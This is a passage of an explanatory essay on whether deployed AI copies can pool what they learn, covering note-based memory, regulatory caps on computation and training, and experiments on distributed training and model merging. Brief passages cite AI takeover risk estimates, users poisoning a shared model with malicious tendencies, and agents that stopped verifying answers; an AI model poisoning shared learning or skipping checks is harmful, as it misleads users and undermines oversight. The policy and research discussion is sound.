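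The column is right about most of today's products but less convincing about what is possible. The researchers whose model edited its own weights in November call the separation of training and inference "a limit of our tools", according to The Rio Times. In another experiment that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 percent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. But neither result amounts to learning on the job. In the self-editing experiment, each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it faced and absorb new information without losing the old. In early 2026 no one had shown a system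 that could do this.

The column also argues that learning from everyone would take too much computation, since answering users already takes so much. It relies partly on a chatbot's own estimates. But a provider doesn't have to train on everything. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so one pass over a well-chosen 1 percent of what the copies handle would add only about 3 percent to the total.

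Choosing that 1 percent is harder, because the column is right that conversations are full of jokes, mistakes and deliberate attempts to mislead. Faster chips won't solve this problem. Patel himself warns that if a model merges what it learns from different users, one of them could try to plant a malicious tendency that would then reach everyone. A manipulated conversation can't change the model for other users while the weights stay fixed.

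### Rounding errors and conflicting updates

Hinton often says that digital copies do "exactly" the same thing, and the column objects that they don't. Besides the rounding differences already described, copies may draw random numbers in a different order. But a model can still be copied exactly, because two machines can hold identical weights even if their calculations and outputs differ slightly.

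Pooling also works without identical calculations. Suppose rounding changed the two gradients in the earlier one-weight example from −2 and −4 to −2.002 and −3.996. The average would be −2.999 instead of −3, and the weight would move to 0.2999 instead of 0.3. The copies stay identical as long as they all apply the same average, and the next gradient is calculated at the new weight, so it partly corrects the error. The objection is a fair criticism of Hinton's wording, but it barely weakens the argument.

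The column's last technical objection is that one copy's experience may call for raising a weight while another's calls for lowering it. Hinton answers that the copies change their weights by "the average of what everybody wants", as quoted by CEOInterviews. Whether averaging is good enough depends on why the changes conflict.

Suppose two firms use copies of a model whose output is a single weight, w. Firm A needs an output of 1 and firm B needs 3. At w = 2, A's gradient is 1 and B's is −1, so they cancel and the model stays at 2, which suits neither firm. Now add a second weight, v, that affects the output only when the customer is firm B, so that A gets w and B gets w + v. Starting from w = 2 and v = 0, the gradients for w still cancel, but the average gradient for v is −0.5, so v rises. With more steps the model reaches w = 1 and v = 2, which gives both firms the output they need.

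Opposite signals for one weight are therefore no obstacle in themselves. They occur all the time in ordinary training, because different examples in the same batch pull on the same weights. They become a problem when nothing in the input explains the disagreement, such as when two users give contradictory accounts of the same event, because averaging the signals doesn't show which account is right.

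### Notes instead of new weights

Other skeptics think deployed models can do without weight changes. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes this case in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's June essay. He expects language models to learn continually, though not in the way humans do, and compares the demand for humanlike learning to insisting that an aircraft work like a bird. Models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and he thinks that with more powerful models and better memory features, the results will be indistinguishable from human learning.

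An online essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, describes how this could work. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that it will always see, such as a company's preference for German, and longer documentation that it can look up. Developers could train the model to write useful notes by having a fresh copy attempt further tasks with them, then rewarding the model for the copy's success and penalizing the notes' length. Some of the tasks would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes.

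The essay estimates how long such a memory would last. If a model can read a million tokens at once and needs half of them for its current task, 500,000 remain for memories. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could compress the old notes and carry on.

Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks in each of four settings, including a code repository and a database. Sixteen copies attempted each task in parallel, so the experiment also tested pooling on a small scale. Without learning, the copies succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning on their attempts raised this to 37.0 percent. Giving every copy the records of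 earlier successful attempts raised it to 49.4 percent, and doing both raised it to 51.6 percent.

But in the database tasks, the copies that relied on records also increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to test them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. The experiment was also short, with between 21 and 44 tasks in each setting, so it can't show whether text would keep its advantage after years of experience.

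Text-based learning did worse when the subject changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods for teaching a model with 8 billion weights to use software tools, then answer finance questions, then answer biology questions. One method, which repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, improved its finance results by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. A distillation method that changed the weights ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The paper concludes that changing the prompt is not enough in most situations. These results are weaker evidence against a searchable library, which could store finance and biology notes separately.

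Skill is the harder problem. One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from text in its context but can't learn to play as well as the best humans that way. The essay's author replied that a copy could write down its mistakes and the next copy would play better after reading them. That would probably help, but world-class play requires much more than notes on past mistakes.

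In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a better reply to Patel's example of students who try to learn the saxophone from one another's notes. He says that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument. Programs are text too, and a chess engine contains far more skill than any book of advice. Copies could therefore share some skills perfectly without changing their weights. This works only when someone can turn the skill into a program, which is much easier for chess than for calming an angry customer.

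### What this view concedes about pooling

Even if Lambert is right, copies could still pool a great deal, because any copy can read another's notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates that a model reads about 100,000 words a second and a person about 10, so a shared library should be much more useful to copies than to human colleagues. Copies can share facts and advice this way, but the essay accepts that the model itself becomes more intelligent only when the developer releases a new version.

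A long context is harder to share than a note. As a model reads, it builds an internal state for each token, which depends on the text that came before. Two copies that have each read a million tokens can't simply average or join their states. A third copy could read both texts from the beginning, but a thousand copies would have a billion tokens between them, a thousand times what the model in the essay's example can read at once. Each copy therefore has to summarize its experience for the others, which don't learn whatever the summary leaves out.

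*Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes a trade-off in which learning stored in weights is tied to a particular model and hard to transfer to other agents, whereas text is portable but keeps getting longer. If each solved problem adds a note of similar size, the amount a copy must read to cover the whole memory grows in proportion to the number of problems. The paper keeps the reading constant by retrieving a limited selection from memory for each new problem. For copies of one model, the difficulty of transferring weights matters less, since they start with the same weights, but the growth of the text matters more, because every extra copy adds to it.

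The two sides may also be closer than they seem, since they disagree partly about how long a lesson takes to get from one copy into the weights of all of them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that if the time between releases shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the result would be the same as continual learning. A reader added that anyone who publishes their notes online is already teaching future models, since developers train on public text.

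### Knowledge that stays in one place

As with the biologist's slides in Patel's example, much of what a new employee learns is local: who approves expenses, which customer needs careful handling, why the old database has two columns for the same thing. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats picking up such details as the main purpose of learning on the job. Sharing them widely could even do harm. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tended to bring up stored notes when they were irrelevant.

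Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, emphasizes a different limit, which is that companies have reason to withhold their knowledge. In a July 2026 blog post he warned them that when they use AI they give away knowledge on top of the fees, according to Fortune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are stealing their know-how* (2026). Models learn from people's prompts and especially from their corrections, and AI companies could use that know-how to compete with their own customers. Nadella wants firms to keep their data in private learning systems. Microsoft stands to benefit from this advice, because it sells cloud services on which firms could build those systems.

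According to Inc. Russia, a startup called Trajectory already lets customers retrain a freely available model on feedback from their own work, and its clients include Harvey, a legal AI company. This retraining changes the model's weights, but the lessons can stay with the customer.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. A firm would have no reason to hide its knowledge from competitors if that knowledge were useless elsewhere, so Nadella's warning makes sense only if much of it is valuable to others. In an earlier exchange with Patel, quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, he agreed that a single model that saw all the data and learned continuously would mean "game set match". He did not expect this, because customers use several competing models and so no one model sees everything.

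It also takes only a small share of general lessons to make pooling worthwhile. Suppose each of N copies learns L different lessons, and a fraction g of them would help every other copy. With pooling, each copy ends up with

L[1 + g(N − 1)]

useful lessons. If there are 10,000 copies and only one lesson in a thousand is useful elsewhere, each copy still gets about 11 times as many as it would have learned alone. The formula assumes that the copies don't keep discovering the same things, which they probably would. If all 10,000 learn the same ten general lessons, pooling adds almost nothing once every copy has them. What matters is how many different general lessons there are, not how much of a job is local.

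Copies can also share local knowledge with other copies working in the same place. A bank that runs 5,000 copies could pool everything they learn about the bank without sharing it with anyone else. And a model that has adapted to fifty laboratories might adapt faster to the next one, even if nothing it learned about the first fifty applies there.

### What evidence would decide

Whether a model's weights can safely change in use is an engineering question. A product that updated its weights daily for several months, improved at its work, and kept its scores on older tasks and safety tests would be convincing evidence that they can. The choice between notes and weights is also an engineering question. Researchers could give one copy the notes from a year of practice, train another on the same year, and compare them on unfamiliar problems. The two copies should differ most on skills that are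 hard to write down or program.

Better algorithms can reveal how much workplaces have in common, but they can't increase it. To test how much hospitals share, a developer could train a model on what copies learned in half of a group of hospitals, then send it to the other half alongside a copy without that training. If the trained copy became useful much sooner, its lessons were general. Repeating the test with more hospitals would show when additional copies stopped contributing anything new.

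Permission to train on customers' work depends on the law and on what customers will agree to. The best evidence would come from contracts, particularly how many firms accept a discount or a better model in return for letting a provider train on their most valuable work.

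## The view that parallel running or shared learning should be limited

Some researchers and politicians think governments should limit how AI systems run or what developers can train them on. Most of them want to keep AI from becoming too powerful, or to slow it down while people prepare, and few are worried about pooling itself. Their rules would restrict pooling or parallel running as a side effect.

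### Reasons for a limit

One worry is how much work many copies could do. In a 2026 paper on automated AI research, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors warned that once AI systems match expert AI researchers, a single developer could run a workforce equal to "millions" of top human researchers. Their co-authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

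A developer wouldn't need millions of copies for this. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can run for all 8,760. If copies also work ten times as fast, each one does the work of about 44 people, and 100,000 copies do the work of 4.4 million. The gain would be smaller where the work can't be divided or researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, writes in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, to gain time to build the security and institutions that would let them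 stop later.

A large group of copies might also be dangerous even if no single copy is. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who would count a "massive cluster of AIs" as superintelligent if it were collectively smarter than all of humanity. By that definition, a regulator who tested copies only one at a time could miss a superintelligence.

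The other worry is that a model could keep learning after a regulator has approved it. An approval applies to the weights the regulator tested. If the developer then trains the model on what its copies do at work, the weights will have changed within a few months, and the model may have abilities that nobody has checked. Pooling speeds this up because the model can learn from all its copies at once. If 10,000 copies each work for one day, it can draw on about 27 years of experience.

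These worries call for different rules. A cap on the number of copies would shrink the workforce without stopping each copy from learning. If learning were banned instead, the model would stay as it was when approved, but a company could still run any number of copies.

### A cap on the rate of computation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has proposed the most specific limit on running AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. One of his reasons is that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups much larger and more effective than any human organization.

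Aguirre proposes two caps on computation in a chapter called *How to not build AGI*. The first would limit the total computation behind any output of a model, including the model's training, to 10²⁷ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The second, an inference cap, would limit the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both numbers. Aguirre intends the first cap to keep AI from becoming too powerful and the second to keep it from operating too quickly.

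The inference cap applies to a whole system, which he describes as connected neural networks together with other software. Copies that work together might therefore have to share one allowance, while copies that never communicate might each get their own. The number of copies the cap permits depends heavily on whether a regulator counts them as one system or several.

The cap on total computation could also restrict learning, since further training would add to a model's total. A model that trained continuously at the maximum rate would reach its lifetime limit of 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

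Aguirre chose computation because it is easier to control than software. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost and send it across a border, but AI chips are scarce and expensive, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. He compares the chips to enriched uranium. Chips can also help enforce the rules, much as many phones accept only approved operating systems.

One method is metering, in which a regulator would license a chip to do a certain amount of computation before it needed a new license. If each license covered only a small amount, the regulator could turn a model off by withholding the next one. Another method is to limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second, for example, a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach the inference cap, so lists that kept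 clusters smaller than that would enforce the cap.

Aguirre accepts that the caps are crude, because computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do, and capability is only a rough guide to danger. He doubts the caps would prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless they were set quite low. He would therefore also make companies strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three of his properties, and require licenses for the most capable models. Better algorithms might force governments to lower the caps, or make computation largely irrelevant.

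### Many copies that don't teach the developer

*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, takes almost the opposite approach. It would let companies run as many copies as customers will pay for, but reduce what the companies can do to improve their models. The proposal followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

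Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop new models. Under the group's main proposal, each leading company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to run models for outside customers. This would take chips away from research without cutting off the company's income. At least another 25 percent would go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

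Safety research can be hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, so the group would require companies to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that disguised other research as safety work would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The group would begin with a safety share of around 5 percent and raise it only once the arrangement was working.

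The 70 percent rule has a loophole, because copies that serve customers also produce training data. A company could ask an outside firm to run its model on thousands of practice tasks and sell back the scored attempts. It could also train on its own records of what customers' copies did. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data or any other data saved while serving them.

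This is a ban on learning from deployment, although the group presents it as a way to enforce the 70 percent rule and doesn't argue that lessons from customers are especially dangerous. It could still be the most important part of the proposal. Without the ban, a rule that moved chips from research to customers would speed up learning if Patel is right that models will learn mainly at work.

As described, the ban covers only training, so copies could probably still share notes. That could be a large exception, since in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, sharing records of earlier successes helped copies more than retraining them did. To stop copies from sharing notes too, a regulator would have to restrict what they can store and read, which would also remove memory features that customers find useful.

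A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power tripled in a year, the 5 percent left for research would equal 15 percent of what it had before. The group also points out that fixed shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research.

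The group also describes stricter and more flexible versions. If the customer share were 100 percent, companies would have to leave idle any chips that customers weren't using, and all frontier training would stop. Companies could still stockpile data and find cheaper ways to run existing models. Another version would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, which restricts which copies do research instead of how many.

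If governments could carry it out well, the group would prefer a version in which independent assessors estimate the danger each company poses. The government might, for instance, require the chance of an existential catastrophe to stay below 1 percent a month. A company could then learn from its deployed copies if it convinced the assessors that doing so was safe.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term plan is international. Its detailed scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation instead of a forecast, describes the US and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One measure is to modify chips so that they can run models but not train them. If companies kept large numbers of chips and the agreement collapsed, they could switch from serving customers to training, and AI could advance extremely fast. To address this danger, the group proposes "mutually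 assured compute destruction", an arrangement named after the nuclear standoff.

### Limits on training alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would also let people keep using existing models. The draft international agreement its researchers published in 2025 focuses on training and research. It would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's total, and limit further training of a finished model to 10²³ FLOP. It would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would let developers do more within the same limits.

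The limit on further training would still allow a fair amount of pooling. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a conventional model with a trillion weights could learn from about 17 billion tokens before reaching the limit of 10²³ operations. If 10,000 copies each brought back a million tokens of new text, the total would be 10 billion, which is under the limit. How much pooling the limit allowed over time would depend on whether regulators counted daily updates separately or added them together. The ban on research might also stop developers from working out how to make such updates useful.

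This approach accepts the risks of existing models in return for stopping more dangerous ones. It would do little to limit the size of the AI workforce, because a company could run any number of copies of a permitted model. The tradeoff is reasonable if the main danger is a future system with new abilities, but less so if a very large group of copies of existing models could already do serious harm.

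### Counting copies

No country appears to have a law limiting how many copies of a model may run at once, and none of these proposals sets a number. A cap on the number of copies would be easy to get around unless it also limited speed. In the earlier example, a company restricted to 50,000 copies could do the same amount of work by running each one twice as fast. A limit on computation covers both speed and number, and a regulator can check it on the chips.

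In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider limits on copying for a different reason. They discuss AI systems that might deserve moral and political rights and could copy themselves very quickly. If every copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies could win an election, and if every copy were entitled to a basic income, no government could afford it. Societies might therefore have to regulate copying or change how they give out votes and benefits. The argument concerns minds with rights, so it doesn't directly support limiting the copies that a company runs as a service.

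Aguirre suggests banning systems that replicate themselves, along with several other kinds he considers intrinsically dangerous. Such a ban would stop an AI system from spreading on its own, but a company could still start a million copies.

The best-known bill in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death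 penalty" for companies, but doesn't mention copies, replication or shared learning.

The bill also bans any system that has one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists among these the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping people design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

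The trait of self-modification could affect pooling, depending on how courts read it. A model that changed its own weights as it worked would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a model would qualify if its developer retrained it every night on records from its copies, since the developer would be modifying it, even though it could learn just as fast.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, since its sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI. In September 2026, the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support.

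In March 2026 Sanders had also introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would slow growth in the number of copies by limiting where companies can run them. Companies could still run more copies in their existing data centers by installing better chips or making their models more efficient.

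Other campaigners want to ban only superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that could outcompete humanity. He runs the nonprofit ControlAI, whose draft US bill would let other AI development continue. He argues that slowing progress toward superintelligence would do nothing to remove the danger. Christiano would presumably answer that the extra time makes it possible to stop.

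### The case against limits

Opponents argue that limits would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill by saying that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection is strongest against a broad pause. It is weaker against the 70 percent rule, which would give customers more access to existing models but make them wait longer for better ones. If learning on the job is as valuable as Patel expects, banning it would sacrifice large benefits even though every copy could keep running.

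The AI Futures Project thinks the world could still grow rich under strict limits. In *AI 2040*, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or around 70 percent a year, despite severe restrictions on AI and robots. That figure comes from the group's own economic model, and people who expect AI to transform the economy more slowly will doubt it.

Limits could also give a few people too much power. A regulator who can turn off a model by withholding a license could use that power against political opponents. The AI Futures Project sees this as a weakness of its own risk-based option, since a hostile government could claim that a company it disliked was too dangerous. A fixed share of computing power would apply equally to every leading company, so abuse would be easier to spot. One reader of *AI 2040* thought it more likely that the US government would take over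 the AI companies. If leaders really believed that superintelligence was coming and was that dangerous, the reader argued, they would be unlikely to leave it to private companies.

Supporters of limits reply that power will become concentrated without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warned in a post quoted by CBS News that companies that managed to control superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Voters can influence a regulator more easily than they can influence a private company. But metering would give governments direct control over machines that much of the economy might depend on, so it matters a great deal who can withhold a license and whether a court can overrule them.

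Enforcement would also require surveillance. Aguirre argues that it could be light, because regulators would need only reports from the chips, not the data or models on them, and anyone could inspect the reporting software. He concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller users under the rules. He would require reports on any model that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, which takes about 1,000 chips at 10¹⁵ each. If chips became 100 times faster, ten would reach that threshold. A ban on learning from deployment raises a different privacy problem, since auditors may need to examine a company's training data to check that it contains no customer records.

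A country that limits its own companies may also fall behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. If the US companies stopped, China would need roughly a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms American companies discovered. The United States could therefore slow down briefly on its own, but a ten-year delay would need an international agreement.

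Patel makes the objection most closely tied to pooling. Many proposed rules assume that a developer finishes training a model, has it tested and then releases it. If the main model changes every day, as he expects, there will be no single moment before release for regulators to focus on. He thinks it would be a mistake to lock in rules now for a technology that may look very different in a year. If governments do want to check models, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

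Patel's argument is a strong one against relying on a single approval before release. Sanders and Casar would require such an approval, but according to their summary, the new agency would also monitor advanced systems at every stage of their life, which is closer to what Patel wants. Continual learning would also undermine the 70 percent rule if companies could train on customers' work, because a copy serving a customer would also be improving the model. The ban on learning from deployment would prevent this by keeping the two activities separate. Patel's argument therefore shows how much such a ban would forbid, but not that it would stop working.

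Regular inspections have a weakness of their own. Suppose tests show that a model is a distance m below some dangerous level of ability, and that it improves at a rate v. Inspectors then have to return within a time of

m/v

to be sure of catching it before it reaches that level. If quarterly inspections are just frequent enough and pooling makes the model learn four times as fast, inspectors would have to come about every three weeks. A safe schedule therefore depends on how quickly a model improves when its copies learn at work, which regulators could measure only after companies had started to deploy such models.

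## Can separately learned changes be combined without loss?

Copies that average their gradients at every step learn as much as a single learner with all their data. Deployed copies would more likely learn separately for hours or weeks and combine the results afterward, which doesn't guarantee the same outcome. In experiments, the loss from combining late ranges from nothing measurable to almost everything the copies learned. It depends mainly on how many copies there are, how long they train apart and how different their experience is.

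### Why copies drift apart

The earlier model with one weight shows the problem. Copy A has the example (1, 2) and copy B has (2, 2). If each trains alone to the end, A reaches w = 2 and B reaches w = 1, and each fits its own example perfectly. The average of the two weights, 1.5, fits neither example, and its squared errors add up to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Training jointly on both examples gives w = 1.2, which lowers the total to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

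The average is wrong because it counts both copies' values equally. B's input is twice as large as A's, so the same change in w adds four times as much to B's squared error. When the copies average gradients, B's larger gradients pull w toward 1. Once both have finished training, their gradients are zero, and the final values of w don't show how much each copy's error would rise if w changed. Counting B's value four times as heavily as A's gives the right result, (2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.2. In a large network, the equivalent information is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too big to store, so practical methods approximate it.

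Averaging more often reduces the error. Suppose the copies work in rounds. In each round, they start from the same weight, take some steps separately (each subtracting a tenth of the gradient), and then average their weights. With one step per round, they end at 1.2. With five steps they settle at about 1.31, for a total error of 0.86, and with ten at about 1.40, for an error of 0.99. More rounds don't reduce these errors, because the copies move apart in the same way each time. Researchers call this client drift. If A and B had similar examples, they would move in nearly the same direction and lose little by averaging.

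### Averaging at intervals

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, which trains a model on people's phones without collecting their messages and photos, but allows some drift between the phones' copies. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains on its own data, often for several passes, and returns its new weights. The server averages these, giving more influence to phones with more data, and starts the next round from the result. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging gradients at every step. But if the server averaged the weights only once, after the phones had finished training, the result could in the worst case be no better than a model trained on a single phone.

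DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, applies the idea to language models. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023 for data centers with slow connections between them. Each worker, a group of chips holding one copy of the model, trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often 30, then calculates how far its weights have moved since the round began. The system averages these changes and uses the result like a gradient to update the shared weights. The update has momentum, so it also moves partly in the direction of earlier updates. Every worker then adopts the new shared weights and starts again.

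The method works well with a few workers, especially for large models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text. With eight workers, the loss was 3.9 percent higher for a model with 35 million weights and 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, two workers did slightly better than data parallelism and four did 0.29 percent worse. Communication fell by a factor of more than 100.

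The harm grows with the number of workers. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, divided the training of a model with 178 million weights among up to 128 workers. They also tested their own variant, IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the directions in the averaged update so that a few don't dominate. The table shows how much higher the loss was than with data parallelism.

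| Workers | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 32 | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| 128 | 16.5% | 9.7% |

A loss 16.5 percent higher is a serious setback. Shrinking a conventionally trained model to about one-fifth of its size would raise its loss by the same amount, according to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their own results, though the two groups used different text. Training apart for longer had a smaller effect. With eight workers, increasing the number of steps between averages from 30 to 240 raised DiLoCo's gap from 2.4 to 4.4 percent.

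Some of the loss can arise at the first step, before the copies have drifted apart. Modern training methods rescale each gradient before applying it, and averaging rescaled gradients gives a different result from rescaling their average. In an extreme case, the method keeps only each gradient's sign. If three copies have gradients of 3, −1 and −1, the average is positive, but two of the three signs are negative, so the combined update moves the weight in the wrong direction. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better choice of rescaling noticeably reduced the loss of quality from training with up to 96 workers, but did not eliminate it.

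Other researchers have used such methods on a larger scale. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models at Google on eight workers that did not wait for one another. The models, with up to 9 billion weights, matched conventionally trained ones on text and image tests while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained over ordinary internet connections by separate participants who were rewarded for contributing computing power. Their computers compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some tests of common sense. The comparison is only rough, because LLaMA-2 had nearly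 twice as much training text and the two projects used different data.

One experiment gave a much worse result. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, trained a small chatbot with eight workers that averaged every 100 steps. Its loss fell smoothly, but after further training for conversation it scored 25 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing, while a conventionally trained version scored 33 percent. Switching to ordinary training for the later stages didn't fix the problem. Acker and colleagues attribute it to lasting drift in how the workers represented information. Poor tuning could also explain it, since the first stage already left a gap in loss of 0.15 to 0.20, whereas Charles and colleagues had a gap of about 0.05 at the same model size. Douillard and colleagues also report that their method did not hinder later training.

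These results lend some support to Hinton's argument, but the conditions were favorable. The workers mostly trained on random shares of the same kind of text, so they had similar things to learn. The changes learned by a copy in a hospital and a copy in a law firm would diverge more.

The tests also kept the total amount of text fixed, so each added worker left less text for the others to train on. Deployed copies, by contrast, would each add new experience. Combining them could therefore produce a model with much more knowledge than any single copy, even if it fell well short of an ideal model trained on all their experience together.

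### Merging models that learned different things

Model merging is a harder test, because the models usually learn different subjects and combine only once. Developers start from one base model and train separate versions, often called experts, on subjects such as mathematics and biology. For each expert they calculate a task vector, which is its weights minus the base model's weights. If θ₀ is the base model and τ₁ to τₖ are the task vectors of k experts, the merged model is

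θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₖ)

Setting λ to 1/k averages the k experts, and setting it to 1 adds every change in full. Developers usually try several values and keep the best. Horoi and colleagues point out that a simple version of DiLoCo uses the same formula in every round, so DiLoCo amounts to merging repeatedly, starting early in training.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a popular refinement for experts that change the same weight in opposite directions, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes its three steps. Suppose four experts change a weight by +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.01. The method first discards the +0.01 change as noise because it is so small. The remaining changes add up to a positive number, so it chooses the positive direction. It then averages only the positive changes, which gives +0.4. A plain average of all four would give about +0.15.

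Merging can work well when the base model is large and developers choose the experts carefully. Cohere built Command A, a model with 111 billion weights, partly by merging experts. *Command A* (2025) reports that the merged model scored on average only 1.8 percent lower than the experts did in their own fields, with the largest drop in programming.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models, combining up to nine experts in mathematics, science and programming. The average loss closely followed the formula

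L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is the level it approaches as the number of experts grows, and A and b are constants for a given model size. Six experts gave about 90 percent of the improvement that all nine did. Larger models had a lower L∞, and the choice of merging method mattered less as models and the number of experts grew.

This pattern arises because averaging k task vectors shrinks the random differences between them, so the resulting loss falls in proportion to 1/k. As k grows, the result approaches the average of all the experts' changes. Pooling more experts' changes therefore gives a better estimate of what they have in common, but dilutes a lesson that only one expert learned. The nine experts in this study probably had a lot in common, since they all learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1.

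Results are much worse when the tasks have less in common. Several studies merged adapters, which are compact sets of changes that developers train instead of adjusting every weight. *Compress then Merge* (2026) combined 16 adapters for different image tasks. On a scale where 100 matches the performance of the separate adapters, the base model scored 71.80 and the best existing method that produced a single adapter scored only 72.45, so almost everything the adapters had learned was lost. Merging without compressing the result into one adapter raised the score to 77.96, so the adapter's small size caused part of the loss. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) merged between 2 and 10 adapters and found that performance peaked before 10.

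*CT-Merging* (2026) warns that averages can also hide failures on particular tasks. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) examined 25 groups of adapters and found that about two-thirds lost more than 30 percent on their worst task. Only one group lost no more than 10 percent on every task. The study found the same collapse with every merging method it tried.

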